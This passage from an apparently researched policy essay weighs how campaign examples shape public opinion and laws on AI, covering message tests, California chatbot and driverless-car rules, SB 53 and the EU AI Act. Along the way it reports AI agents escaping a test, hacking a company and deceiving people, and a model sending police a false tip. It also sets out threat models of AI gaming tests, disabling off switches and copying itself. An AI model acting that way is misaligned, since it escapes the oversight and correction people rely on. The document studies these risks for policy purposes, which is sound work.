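When people could worry about every theme, they were about as concerned about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs. In the survey, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about AI's effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing this survey and others, put concern about loss of control at around 60% too. The themes were far apart in the message test, where people had to choose between them.

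Seismic's argument about salience is stronger. People ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A campaign that links AI to unemployment can draw on an existing priority, whereas one about extinction has to create a new one. This fits The Argument's finding that few voters who expect extinction treat AI as a top issue. But a voter who ranks unemployment first and blames AI for it may still not think about advanced AI.

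Seismic also looked for people whom campaigns could mobilise easily. It sorted respondents into 20 groups based on their answers to 15 questions, then selected five groups that were more worried about AI or more exposed to it at work, and more inclined to take civic action. One was the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI a lot and would trust it with tasks such as managing their money, but are very worried about their jobs. Using AI heavily had evidently not reassured them, although someone whose office job is threatened has reasons to worry that are unrelated to the products.

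In focus groups, these people described AI as part of a wider loss of control. One participant from Illinois complained that rich people in technology "just see dollar signs". A campaigner who hears "loss of control" may think the audience has understood the problem of machines that resist correction, when it may be talking about who runs the economy.

Another group, the "World Guardians", worried more about society than about their own jobs. Of these, 57% worried about AI making decisions in warfare and 54% in politics. Such people might respond better to a direct warning than the average American did in the message test, but Trippenbach and colleagues do not report how either group rated the 18 messages.

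In a later survey, Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that worked with Seismic, found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries surveyed earlier. They were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment, both present harms, but expected AI to improve health care.

### Whether people turn away from talk of death

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders cause anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world. If that is right, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention at first, but most people then dismiss it. They also think people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in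 their own lives.

Their own evidence is hard to reconcile with the argument about death. The theme of children was successful, and it was partly about death. Focus-group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. People were willing to read about a death they could imagine. Messages about weapons, which can kill on a huge scale, also did better than those about existential risk.

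Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample from 1983, *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion despite its subject. Their explanation is that people at the time knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it suggests that extinction messages fail because the danger is unfamiliar rather than because it is deadly, in which case a good example could help.

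Other studies also offer little evidence that people dismiss warnings of catastrophe. People rated the danger higher after reading Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and after Soares's talk at Harvard, but neither study shows that they then acted, and action is what Seismic cares about most. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management affects how people respond to AI messages.

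In November 2025, they could also say that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. That claim looks dated given the polls of September 2026, which were taken after AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. Someone who found a message about extinction far-fetched in 2025 might judge it differently now.

### Why FrameWorks advises against talking about gadgets

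FrameWorks became interested in devices after 25 two-hour interviews with Americans. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) reports that people asked about AI tended to think of "smart" devices such as Alexa, Siri and Fitbit watches, whether or not the devices relied on AI. They thought of these more readily than of robots taking over, and rarely thought of the algorithms that help to decide where police patrol or which families social workers investigate.

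FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) argues that people who see AI as a consumer product think of unfairness as a matter of who can afford it. They then overlook people who are harmed by an algorithm without having bought anything. FrameWorks therefore fears that voice assistants will distract people from bias, while a speaker on advanced AI may be more concerned that they will distract people from control problems.

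*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a FrameWorks Institute toolkit for campaigners, advises presenting AI as part of systems such as health care and policing, "not as a stand-alone gadget or app". A good example should name the decision, the data, the inequality behind the data and the people harmed. For instance, if police software uses past arrests to predict crime, it will send more patrols to neighbourhoods that police already patrol heavily.

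FrameWorks and campaigners who warn about advanced AI both want people to see that a system can do harm while working as designed, although they disagree about which harms deserve attention. FrameWorks says that examples about injustice make it harder for people to explain harm away as a "glitch". The listener who heard about the construction zone and wanted better sensors was treating the problem as a glitch.

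FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as people are. Its toolkit also advises against metaphors in which AI "thinks" or "decides". Hou and colleagues found that such wording has little effect on opinions, but explicitly saying that AI lacks awareness is a much stronger intervention than changing verbs.

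### What the FrameWorks findings rest on

The methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* describes four kinds of research. In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions. Six focus groups of six people met online for two hours each in August 2023. Researchers also interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024, asking about AI before and after showing them a text.

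The largest part was three online experiments with 7,867 American adults. FrameWorks randomly assigned each person to read one short text or no text, then asked about bias, policies, priorities and misconceptions about AI. The table shows which research supports each main finding.

| Finding | Research behind it |
|---|---|
| The pattern-finding definition corrects some misconceptions about AI | Pilot survey and focus groups |
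| Adding that AI lacks awareness calms fears of a takeover | Focus groups and interviews |
| Examples of injustice turn the conversation away from existential threats | Focus groups |
| Describing the people behind AI weakens the belief that it doesn't need humans | Experiments and interviews |
| Saying that AI "echoes" the biases of the powerful helps people see that it can cause harm | Experiments |

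The calming effect is one of the less secure findings. At most 86 people could have shown it: the 36 in the focus groups and the 50 interviewed in 2024, who were the only interviewees to read texts that said AI lacked awareness. Only those who feared a takeover beforehand could have felt reassured, and FrameWorks does not say how many did. Neither the groups nor the interviews included a control, so people may have calmed down because they had talked for a while, or because they thought a researcher wanted them to agree with the text.

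The pilot did not have a true control group either, because everyone read some definition of AI. About 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. The definition that mentioned awareness made participants focus less on AI as sentient, but none of the nine questions was about takeover, extinction or loss of control.

The experiments didn't either. Their closest questions asked whether AI could develop a consciousness or work without humans. Two texts about the people who build and run AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2% compared with the control group, though one of the two effects wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. Both texts also said that AI lacks awareness, so it's unclear which part of them made the difference.

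Each experiment compared many texts, which left only about 225 people in each group. With groups of that size, the experiments could reliably detect only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. In the third experiment, FrameWorks compared 14 texts with the control group on five sets of questions. Of those 70 comparisons, three or four would probably reach significance by chance, and FrameWorks mentions no correction for this in the supplement.

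One of those texts came close to using a device as an example. It described AI as part of everyday life, "working in the background" to catch spam, warn of bank fraud and recommend films. FrameWorks published only results that support its recommendations, and it published none for this text. A result showing no effect would have been useful here, although FrameWorks measured views about bias and policy, not about advanced AI.

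FrameWorks dates the experiments from July 2022 to March 2023. Those dates may be wrong, because FrameWorks also says in the supplement that researchers used focus groups in August 2023 to help choose texts for the experiments. Either way, the experiments predate today's models. The first took place before ChatGPT, and none shows how people who have since read about AI agents hacking a company would react to hearing that AI is a process for finding patterns.

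### Reassurance and understanding

Despite its limits, this research is the closest available evidence that people's attention can be redirected. FrameWorks wanted to turn attention away from what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns", and it reports that its focus groups moved from talking about an existential threat to talking about preventing harm.

FrameWorks did not directly test the effect of mentioning a device. It used a definition and examples of injustice, and it moved the conversation towards bias instead of reliability. It also told people explicitly that AI has no awareness and that humans are in charge of it, which a speaker who mentions a robotaxi does not do. That reassurance may have caused most of the effect.

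FrameWorks counts calming these fears as a success, and it probably did improve some people's understanding. Someone who expects their computer to become conscious and resent them has the wrong idea of the danger, and learning that AI works differently from a human mind corrects it.

But machines don't need awareness to escape human control. The cleaning robot that stops an employee from moving a chair does so because it is good at pursuing a badly chosen objective, not because it feels anything. A participant who concludes that AI cannot take over because it is not conscious has replaced one mistake with another. A researcher who records only that participants are calmer cannot tell whether they understand the risk better or have accepted a bad argument against it.

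The definition causes a similar problem. It describes how a system learns from data but leaves out what the system may then do. The toolkit's version adds that AI uses patterns "to make predictions or support decisions", which fits software that advises a social worker but not a model that fills in a form on a police website while carrying out a task it has invented. FrameWorks says that the definition is a starting point and not a full technical account. It also warns that people who hear that AI only processes data may conclude that it is objective and free from error.

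A fairer test would measure what people understand instead of how they feel. After reading the definition, they could explain whether a system without feelings could harm people by pursuing a goal too literally, or whether its makers could always stop it. If the people who had calmed down also gave better answers, FrameWorks could claim to have informed them, but worse answers would be evidence that they had been misled.

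### Tests of direct warnings

Groups that warn directly about superintelligence have published many polls but few tests of their messages. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 Americans and found that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Both organisations want stricter control of advanced AI. Their polls show that such policies are popular, but don't show whether direct warnings increased support for them.

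The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares comes closest to a test of the direct strategy by one of its leading advocates. Noah Wilson ran another small test for the post *Effective AI Outreach*. People read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. Wilson reports that afterwards 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were more supportive of federal regulation.

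People asked straight after reading a persuasive text may exaggerate how much it changed their minds, to please whoever is asking. But the analogy of a child hiring an adult is interesting because it explains the problem of controlling AI through a familiar situation that doesn't involve a device. The child can't judge whether the applicants are honest, and a more capable applicant is more dangerous if dishonest. The example of a robotaxi missing a sign illustrates neither point. Nobody has compared the two examples in an experiment.

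The research group AI Impacts showed Americans written arguments for AI risk in an informal survey, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The results were so confusing that the organisers ran four versions of the survey.

Other campaigners have focused on reaching more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. A popular presenter can bring a warning to a much larger audience, but view counts don't measure how many viewers believed it.

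Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the most detailed recent test, two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of the message. The script favoured regulation. It began with present problems, such as data centres, lost jobs and harm to children, then moved on to a direct warning of catastrophe and then to proposed laws.

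In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

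Linking the present to the future therefore seems to have worked, but the example was a frontier model doing something close to what people fear from advanced AI, not a device or an ordinary present harm. Every group had already heard about jobs and children in the first round, and conservatives still found catastrophe implausible. This fits the earlier suggestion that the type of failure in an example matters more than how familiar the example is.

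The comparison between the rounds is far from a controlled experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and other films, which Engagious thinks gave them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make the danger seem less serious.

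Every group heard about present problems first, so Engagious also did not test whether starting with them helped. A script that opened with the escaped model might have done as well or better. The groups were small, and the published summary does not give scores, name a sponsor or report any answers from weeks later.

The choice of speaker may matter as much as the example. Conservatives distrusted warnings from company leaders, but a petition to prohibit superintelligence has a wider range of supporters. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among its first signatories, alongside the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Conservatives might find a warning from Bannon or Beck more credible than one from Altman, but the petition was not a test of this.

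Engagious also played participants a script in favour of rapid AI development, but they did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Similarly, in a survey of voters reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation and not a risk to fear, while 31% disagreed. Campaigners' opponents may do better by arguing that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Some conservative men in the focus groups had this worry, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

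## How the choice of example shapes laws and policy agendas

Campaigners who talk about jobs, children or robotaxis usually want to change laws as well as worry voters. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that everyday harms can lead, in four steps, to laws that also restrain advanced AI. First, stories about these harms make people rank AI higher among important problems. Politicians then hear complaints about AI from several groups of voters at once, which the paper calls "policy demand". They respond with laws, some of which contain general measures such as independent audits, safety tests before release and legal liability. Finally, those measures also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

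### From a news story to a law

Part of the evidence for the first step is that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine. But people search for things they are curious about, whether or not they consider them a priority, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile. About nine months after that coverage, only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as a top issue.

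For the second step, the paper cites research suggesting that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public cares little about. It also cites a history that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with changing policy since 1945. That history shows that campaigns can succeed, but not how often, because it lists only the successful groups.

Trippenbach and colleagues also make the stronger claim that politicians will not act against powerful interests unless the public treats AI as a priority. California's SB 53, which regulates the most powerful AI models, is a partial counterexample. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, six weeks before the paper appeared, even though the public ranked AI low in Seismic's own survey that summer.

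The history of SB 53 also gives the claim some support. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, after opposition from the technology industry. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, whereas SB 53 only makes companies disclose how much they use outside evaluators. Low salience did not prevent a law on catastrophic risk, but it may have left the law's supporters too weak to get the version they wanted.

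Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They present this as a way of thinking about AI, not as a prediction. The comparison also shows that a successful campaign on one problem could leave a related one untouched. Catalytic converters removed much of the poison from car exhaust but did not reduce the carbon dioxide that contributes to climate change. Similarly, a law might stop chatbots from harming teenagers without helping anyone control a more capable system.

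The paper itself warns that campaigns could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, and that companies might portray the whole subject as a moral panic. California passed one chatbot law about four weeks before the paper appeared and another ten months after it. Together, the two laws give some idea of how likely campaigns are to stall.

### California's chatbot laws

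The first law, SB 243, concerns companion chatbots, which are programs that people talk to as they would to a friend. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an early version, companies would have had to submit their systems to regular outside audits and report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts. Newsom approved the final law, which left out the audits, on October 13, 2025 (California Legislature, *SB 243*, 2025).

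The final law requires companies to have a procedure for preventing chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish its details. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and people injured by a violation can sue, according to Plural Policy's summary. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists what the reports must contain: the company's procedures and the number of times it referred users to a crisis service. A company could comply fully without telling the state anything about what else its model can do.

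The law disappointed campaigners for children. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed industry pressure for weakening it, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. If the story had ended there, it would have been a good example of a stalled campaign.

California passed a much stronger law eleven months later. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes this law, SB 1119, which its supporters named after Adam Raine. The law requires companies to limit how long minors can talk to chatbots, write safety plans and alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The State Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. It revived parts of a bill that had failed the year before.

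SB 1119 also brought back independent audits. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the Attorney General can obtain a report "for cause", according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. The State Senate's press release describes a broader arrangement in which auditors' findings go to the Attorney General. An official who sees every report can notice a problem that several companies share without already suspecting one, as the "for cause" rule would require. The law also sets up an incident reporting system and lets families sue over certain violations.

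This is the best evidence for the third step. A shallow law did not satisfy the campaigners, and within a year of the paper's publication, the death of one teenager had helped to produce three of the general measures the paper favoured: audits, incident reports and liability. SB 53, which was driven by concern about catastrophes, does not require audits, but legislators were evidently willing to require them to protect children.

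However, the audit requirement may have passed because it was narrow. The auditors check whether a company complies with a child-safety law, which threatens its plans much less than a check on whether its model could evade human control would. OpenAI supported the bill and said it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Companies might fight hard against the same audits if auditors could delay the release of a new model.

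A campaign about children can also alienate possible allies. On the same day, Newsom signed a law that requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or exclude those users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto because it thought the law would effectively ban young people from social media. Future laws on advanced AI, such as protections for employees who reveal dangers inside a company, may need the support of such groups.

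### What California requires of driverless cars

The rules for driverless cars are much stricter than those for chatbots. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the rules it adopted in April. A company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. Under the draft rules, the DMV could consult outside experts when reviewing safety cases, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

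The rules also require companies to report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking once their cars are on the road. Police can issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, and companies have to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If local officials declare an emergency zone, a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive.

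On November 11, six days after three Waymo cars entered a closure on Highway 101, the DMV changed the company's permit to keep it off freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the agency said the incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo can return once it shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Potter reports that the agency gave no timetable for its review.

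These conditions treat the incidents as a reliability problem, as the listener in the opening example did. That approach is right for the cars. It also shows how a device example can redirect lawmaking as well as people's thinking. Legislators who learn about AI from robotaxis have a ready-made model of regulation, which is to test the product, record its failures and suspend it until the company fixes them.

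That model depends on being able to learn from small failures. The DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that human drivers have 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about 0.2 crashes over 50,000 miles and about an 82% chance of having none (e^−0.203). A crash-free record over that distance is therefore weak evidence of safety, which is one reason to also require a safety case and reports from the road.

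A company whose cars had driven about 740,000 miles without a crash could be 95% confident that they crashed less often than human drivers. (When an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n.) Robotaxi companies can drive that far. But people would need about 3,000 releases of very powerful AI models without a catastrophe to be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would end in one, and they might not be able to recover from the first failure.

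### Rules compared by what prompted them

The EU has gone furthest in combining both kinds of rule. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act followed product-safety law and sorted AI systems by how people would use them. During the final negotiations in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular, legislators added separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. A familiar product thus helped bring about rules on advanced systems, though chatbots are much closer to advanced AI than cars are.

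| Rule | What prompted it | Main duty | Who oversees it | Relevance to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo freeway restriction (2026) | Cars entering construction zones | Stay off California's freeways until the cars handle them safely | California DMV | A working example of halting a system, but only for vehicles |
| SB 243 (2025) | Teenagers harmed after using chatbots | Prevent self-harm content and report each year | Office of Suicide Prevention; courts | Slight |
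| SB 1119 (2026) | Adam Raine's death | Protect minors, undergo audits and report incidents | California Attorney General; courts | Indirect: creates work for auditors of language models |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps (2026) | Fake sexual images of real people | Do not offer such systems | Mainly national authorities | Very slight |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Unfair or unsafe decisions, as in hiring | Manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight | Mainly national authorities | Indirect |
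| SB 53 (2025) | Warnings of catastrophe | Publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Direct |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Warnings of catastrophe | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Direct |
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models (2024) | ChatGPT and concern about more powerful models | Evaluate models, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Direct |

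Most of these rules already apply. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The nudification ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

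The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, both introduced the nudification ban and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. An outcry over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok had helped to put the ban on the agenda. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, before the outcry, so the ban did not cause it. The outcome therefore only superficially resembles the one that Trippenbach and colleagues feared, in which a shocking harm leads to a narrow ban while broader rules have to wait.

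In this small set of rules, the worry that prompted each rule largely determined what the regulator looks for. SB 53 covers the danger that a model will evade the control of its developer or user. The critical incidents it lists include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. None of the rules prompted by cars, suicide or fake images requires a company to report such deception.

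The comparison cannot show that the examples determined the laws. Legislators who already feared a catastrophe would naturally write a law about catastrophes and choose examples to match. The laws might have been much the same even if their sponsors had used robotaxis as their main example.

The direct laws are also weaker than the rules for cars. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to get a permit before releasing a model. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalties and powers are stronger in the EU, where the Commission can examine a model, order a company to restrict it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

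Laws on advanced AI have more relevant definitions, but the rules for driverless cars provide stronger means of stopping a dangerous system. Legislators could draw on both to control advanced AI. A law could, for instance, require a safety case before a company trains or uses a very powerful model, and allow a regulator to restrict the model after a serious incident. The DMV's rules show that such an arrangement can operate, though its staff can see a car enter a closed lane far more easily than they could judge an AI's aims.

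### What product rules leave out

Some people who worry about advanced AI think product-safety rules would leave control problems untouched, partly because these rules usually start when a company offers something to the public, while a system could become dangerous earlier. No customer was involved when Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police during a task for the company, or when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked another company. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

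Product tests also rely on a system's behaviour in the test predicting its later behaviour. A car does not behave well in order to pass, but a capable AI with an unwanted goal might do so whenever it recognised a test, because failing would lead people to change it. More hours of the same test would not solve that problem. Regulators would need other evidence, such as what is happening inside the model or whether its behaviour changes when there are signs that nobody is watching.

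Rules requiring that people be able to stop a machine have a similar limit. California requires driverless cars to have a manual override that emergency workers can use, and the car does nothing to prevent them. A guaranteed off switch for advanced AI, which most voters favoured in the AI Policy Institute's survey, would protect people only if the system could not disable the switch, copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone not to use it. A legislator who thinks of the switch in a car may require one for AI but overlook the harder task of preventing the system from getting around it.

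But some laws written to address present harms reach further than their original purpose. The office of the Governor of California (2025) announced SB 243 in a package on children and online safety that also contained a general liability rule. Under that rule, people who develop, alter or use AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the technology "acted autonomously". The rule would apply to a far more capable system as much as to a companion chatbot.

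This rule matters for control problems because a company that lost control of a model might argue that "the AI did it by itself." Suppose a model used inside a Californian company wiped a hospital's records while pursuing some other task. The company could not win just by showing that nobody had told the model to do it. The hospital would still have to prove the rest of its case, including that the company was legally at fault and caused the damage.

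Liability encourages companies to prevent accidents because they may have to pay for the damage. It works much less well when the damage would exceed what the company can pay. If an accident could cost $1 trillion and the company could pay at most $50 billion, the company would risk paying for only 5% of the damage. After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. A general liability rule could therefore make companies more careful with systems somewhat stronger than today's, but it could not be the main protection against a catastrophe.

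SB 1119 could also teach people skills they can use in later work on more dangerous systems. Auditors who check chatbots under the law will learn how to test language models and how companies keep records, and the Attorney General's staff will learn how to read an audit. But they might spend all their time on teenagers' conversations and never learn how to look for a model that evades monitoring. Nobody knows yet whether the skills will carry over, because Newsom signed the law only three months ago.

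Future legislation will be a fair test of the last step in Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. If California extends compulsory audits to the companies covered by SB 53, and legislators cite the chatbot audits as a model, a law about a present harm will have helped reduce advanced-AI risk. If the chatbot audits are still confined to children's safety after several years, the argument will look much weaker.

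### Whether talk of extinction delays action on present harms

People who study bias and surveillance often make the opposite complaint, that warnings about extinction take political attention away from the harm AI already does. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called such warnings a ghost story in 2023 and said people were using it to hijack the debate about regulation. Joy Buolamwini, who founded a group that campaigns against biased AI, the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that putting hypothetical dangers first diverts money and legislators' attention. Some critics add that the warnings help AI companies by making their products seem immensely powerful and distracting people from faults they could hold the companies responsible for today.

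Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against this complaint when it is about individual opinions, but not when it is about legislatures and charities, which must divide limited time and money.

Warnings of extinction from AI suddenly became prominent in spring 2023, which allows a rough test of whether such warnings push present harms off the policy agenda. They do not appear to have done so. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

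The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November was a better example of crowding out. Three of its four round tables on risks were related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that countries could address present harms in other international forums, and many of them at home. That division of work was reasonable, but it still meant that government leaders and company executives spent most of those sessions on extreme dangers.

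Groups that worked on present harms kept their funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalised groups, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

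These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but they cannot show what the groups would have received if nobody had warned about extinction. ChatGPT made all AI issues more prominent that year, so funding for work on bias could have grown while its share of all AI funding shrank. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may have reflected earlier priorities.

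Google searches show a similar pattern. A statistical model of searches since January 2022 estimated how interest in extinction from AI affected interest in 14 related subjects, campaigners and organisations. For ten of them, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. For each standard deviation increase in interest in extinction, interest in the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1.

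The model assumed that nothing but general interest in AI affected searches for both extinction and the other subjects. That is unlikely, since a single interview could easily have mentioned both extinction and the Algorithmic Justice League. The search data therefore give little support to the claim of a large distraction, but they cannot rule out a small one.

Later events suggest that rules on present harms and rules on future harms often succeed or fail together. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended its provisions on both catastrophe and bias. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart. In both cases the main political divide seems to have been over how much to regulate, rather than over present versus future harms.

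The companies' behaviour also doesn't fully support either side's account. Many companies opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if talk of extinction simply served the industry, since they should then have welcomed laws about catastrophe. They could still benefit from such talk while resisting binding rules. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI supported SB 1119, so a company's approval doesn't show that a law addresses the wrong danger and may only mean that the company finds the law acceptable.

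Data centre noise helped make AI a local issue before the 2026 midterm elections. It is a present harm with an unusual connection to advanced AI, because companies need the enormous computing power of data centres to train and run their models. A town that blocks a data centre because of noise could slightly slow the development of advanced AI, even if nobody mentioned advanced AI in the debate. But the company may build elsewhere, and a rule that only requires quieter cooling fans would not slow its development.

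### Policies that both camps could support

Several researchers have tried to end the argument between the two camps. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the concerns should not be treated as rivals, because work on one can help with the other. For example, methods for explaining a model's decisions could help rejected job applicants today and help engineers detect dangerous aims in later systems. Governments that learn to deal with present systems should be better prepared for stronger ones.

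In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how capable the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. The labels can therefore hide what people disagree about. For example, people who dismiss the risk of extinction usually do so because they think it is very unlikely, or that nobody can know how likely it is, and rarely because it lies in the future.

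Judged by the same questions, a robotaxi is a poor guide to policy on advanced AI. Robotaxis in a construction zone are narrow systems, and the danger they pose is certain, immediate and limited, so they differ from loss of control in all four respects. An AI agent escaping a test and hacking another company is also a present event, but the system is much more general and the failure could become extreme, so calling both examples "near-term" makes them sound more alike than they are.

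In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a practical compromise based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. A parent might want companies to report incidents because chatbots have harmed children, while a researcher might want the same requirement because a model could escape its developer's control. Both can support the law without agreeing on how likely human extinction is.

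The difficulty comes in writing the details. The parent needs reports about minors and self-harm, while the researcher needs reports about models that deceive their developers, including models that no customer has used. A law that requires companies to report "incidents" will satisfy both only if its definition covers both kinds of incident. Otherwise, the campaigners with the more vivid example will probably shape the definition, and the others will have supported a law that does little for them.

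Trippenbach and colleagues similarly say their own strategy can work only if campaigners and policymakers deliberately present each harm as evidence that AI as a whole needs better governance, and keep going after their first success. A campaign that started with Adam Raine's death would therefore have to ask for audits that also test whether a model evades monitoring, and explain how that test relates to the case of a teenager and a chatbot.
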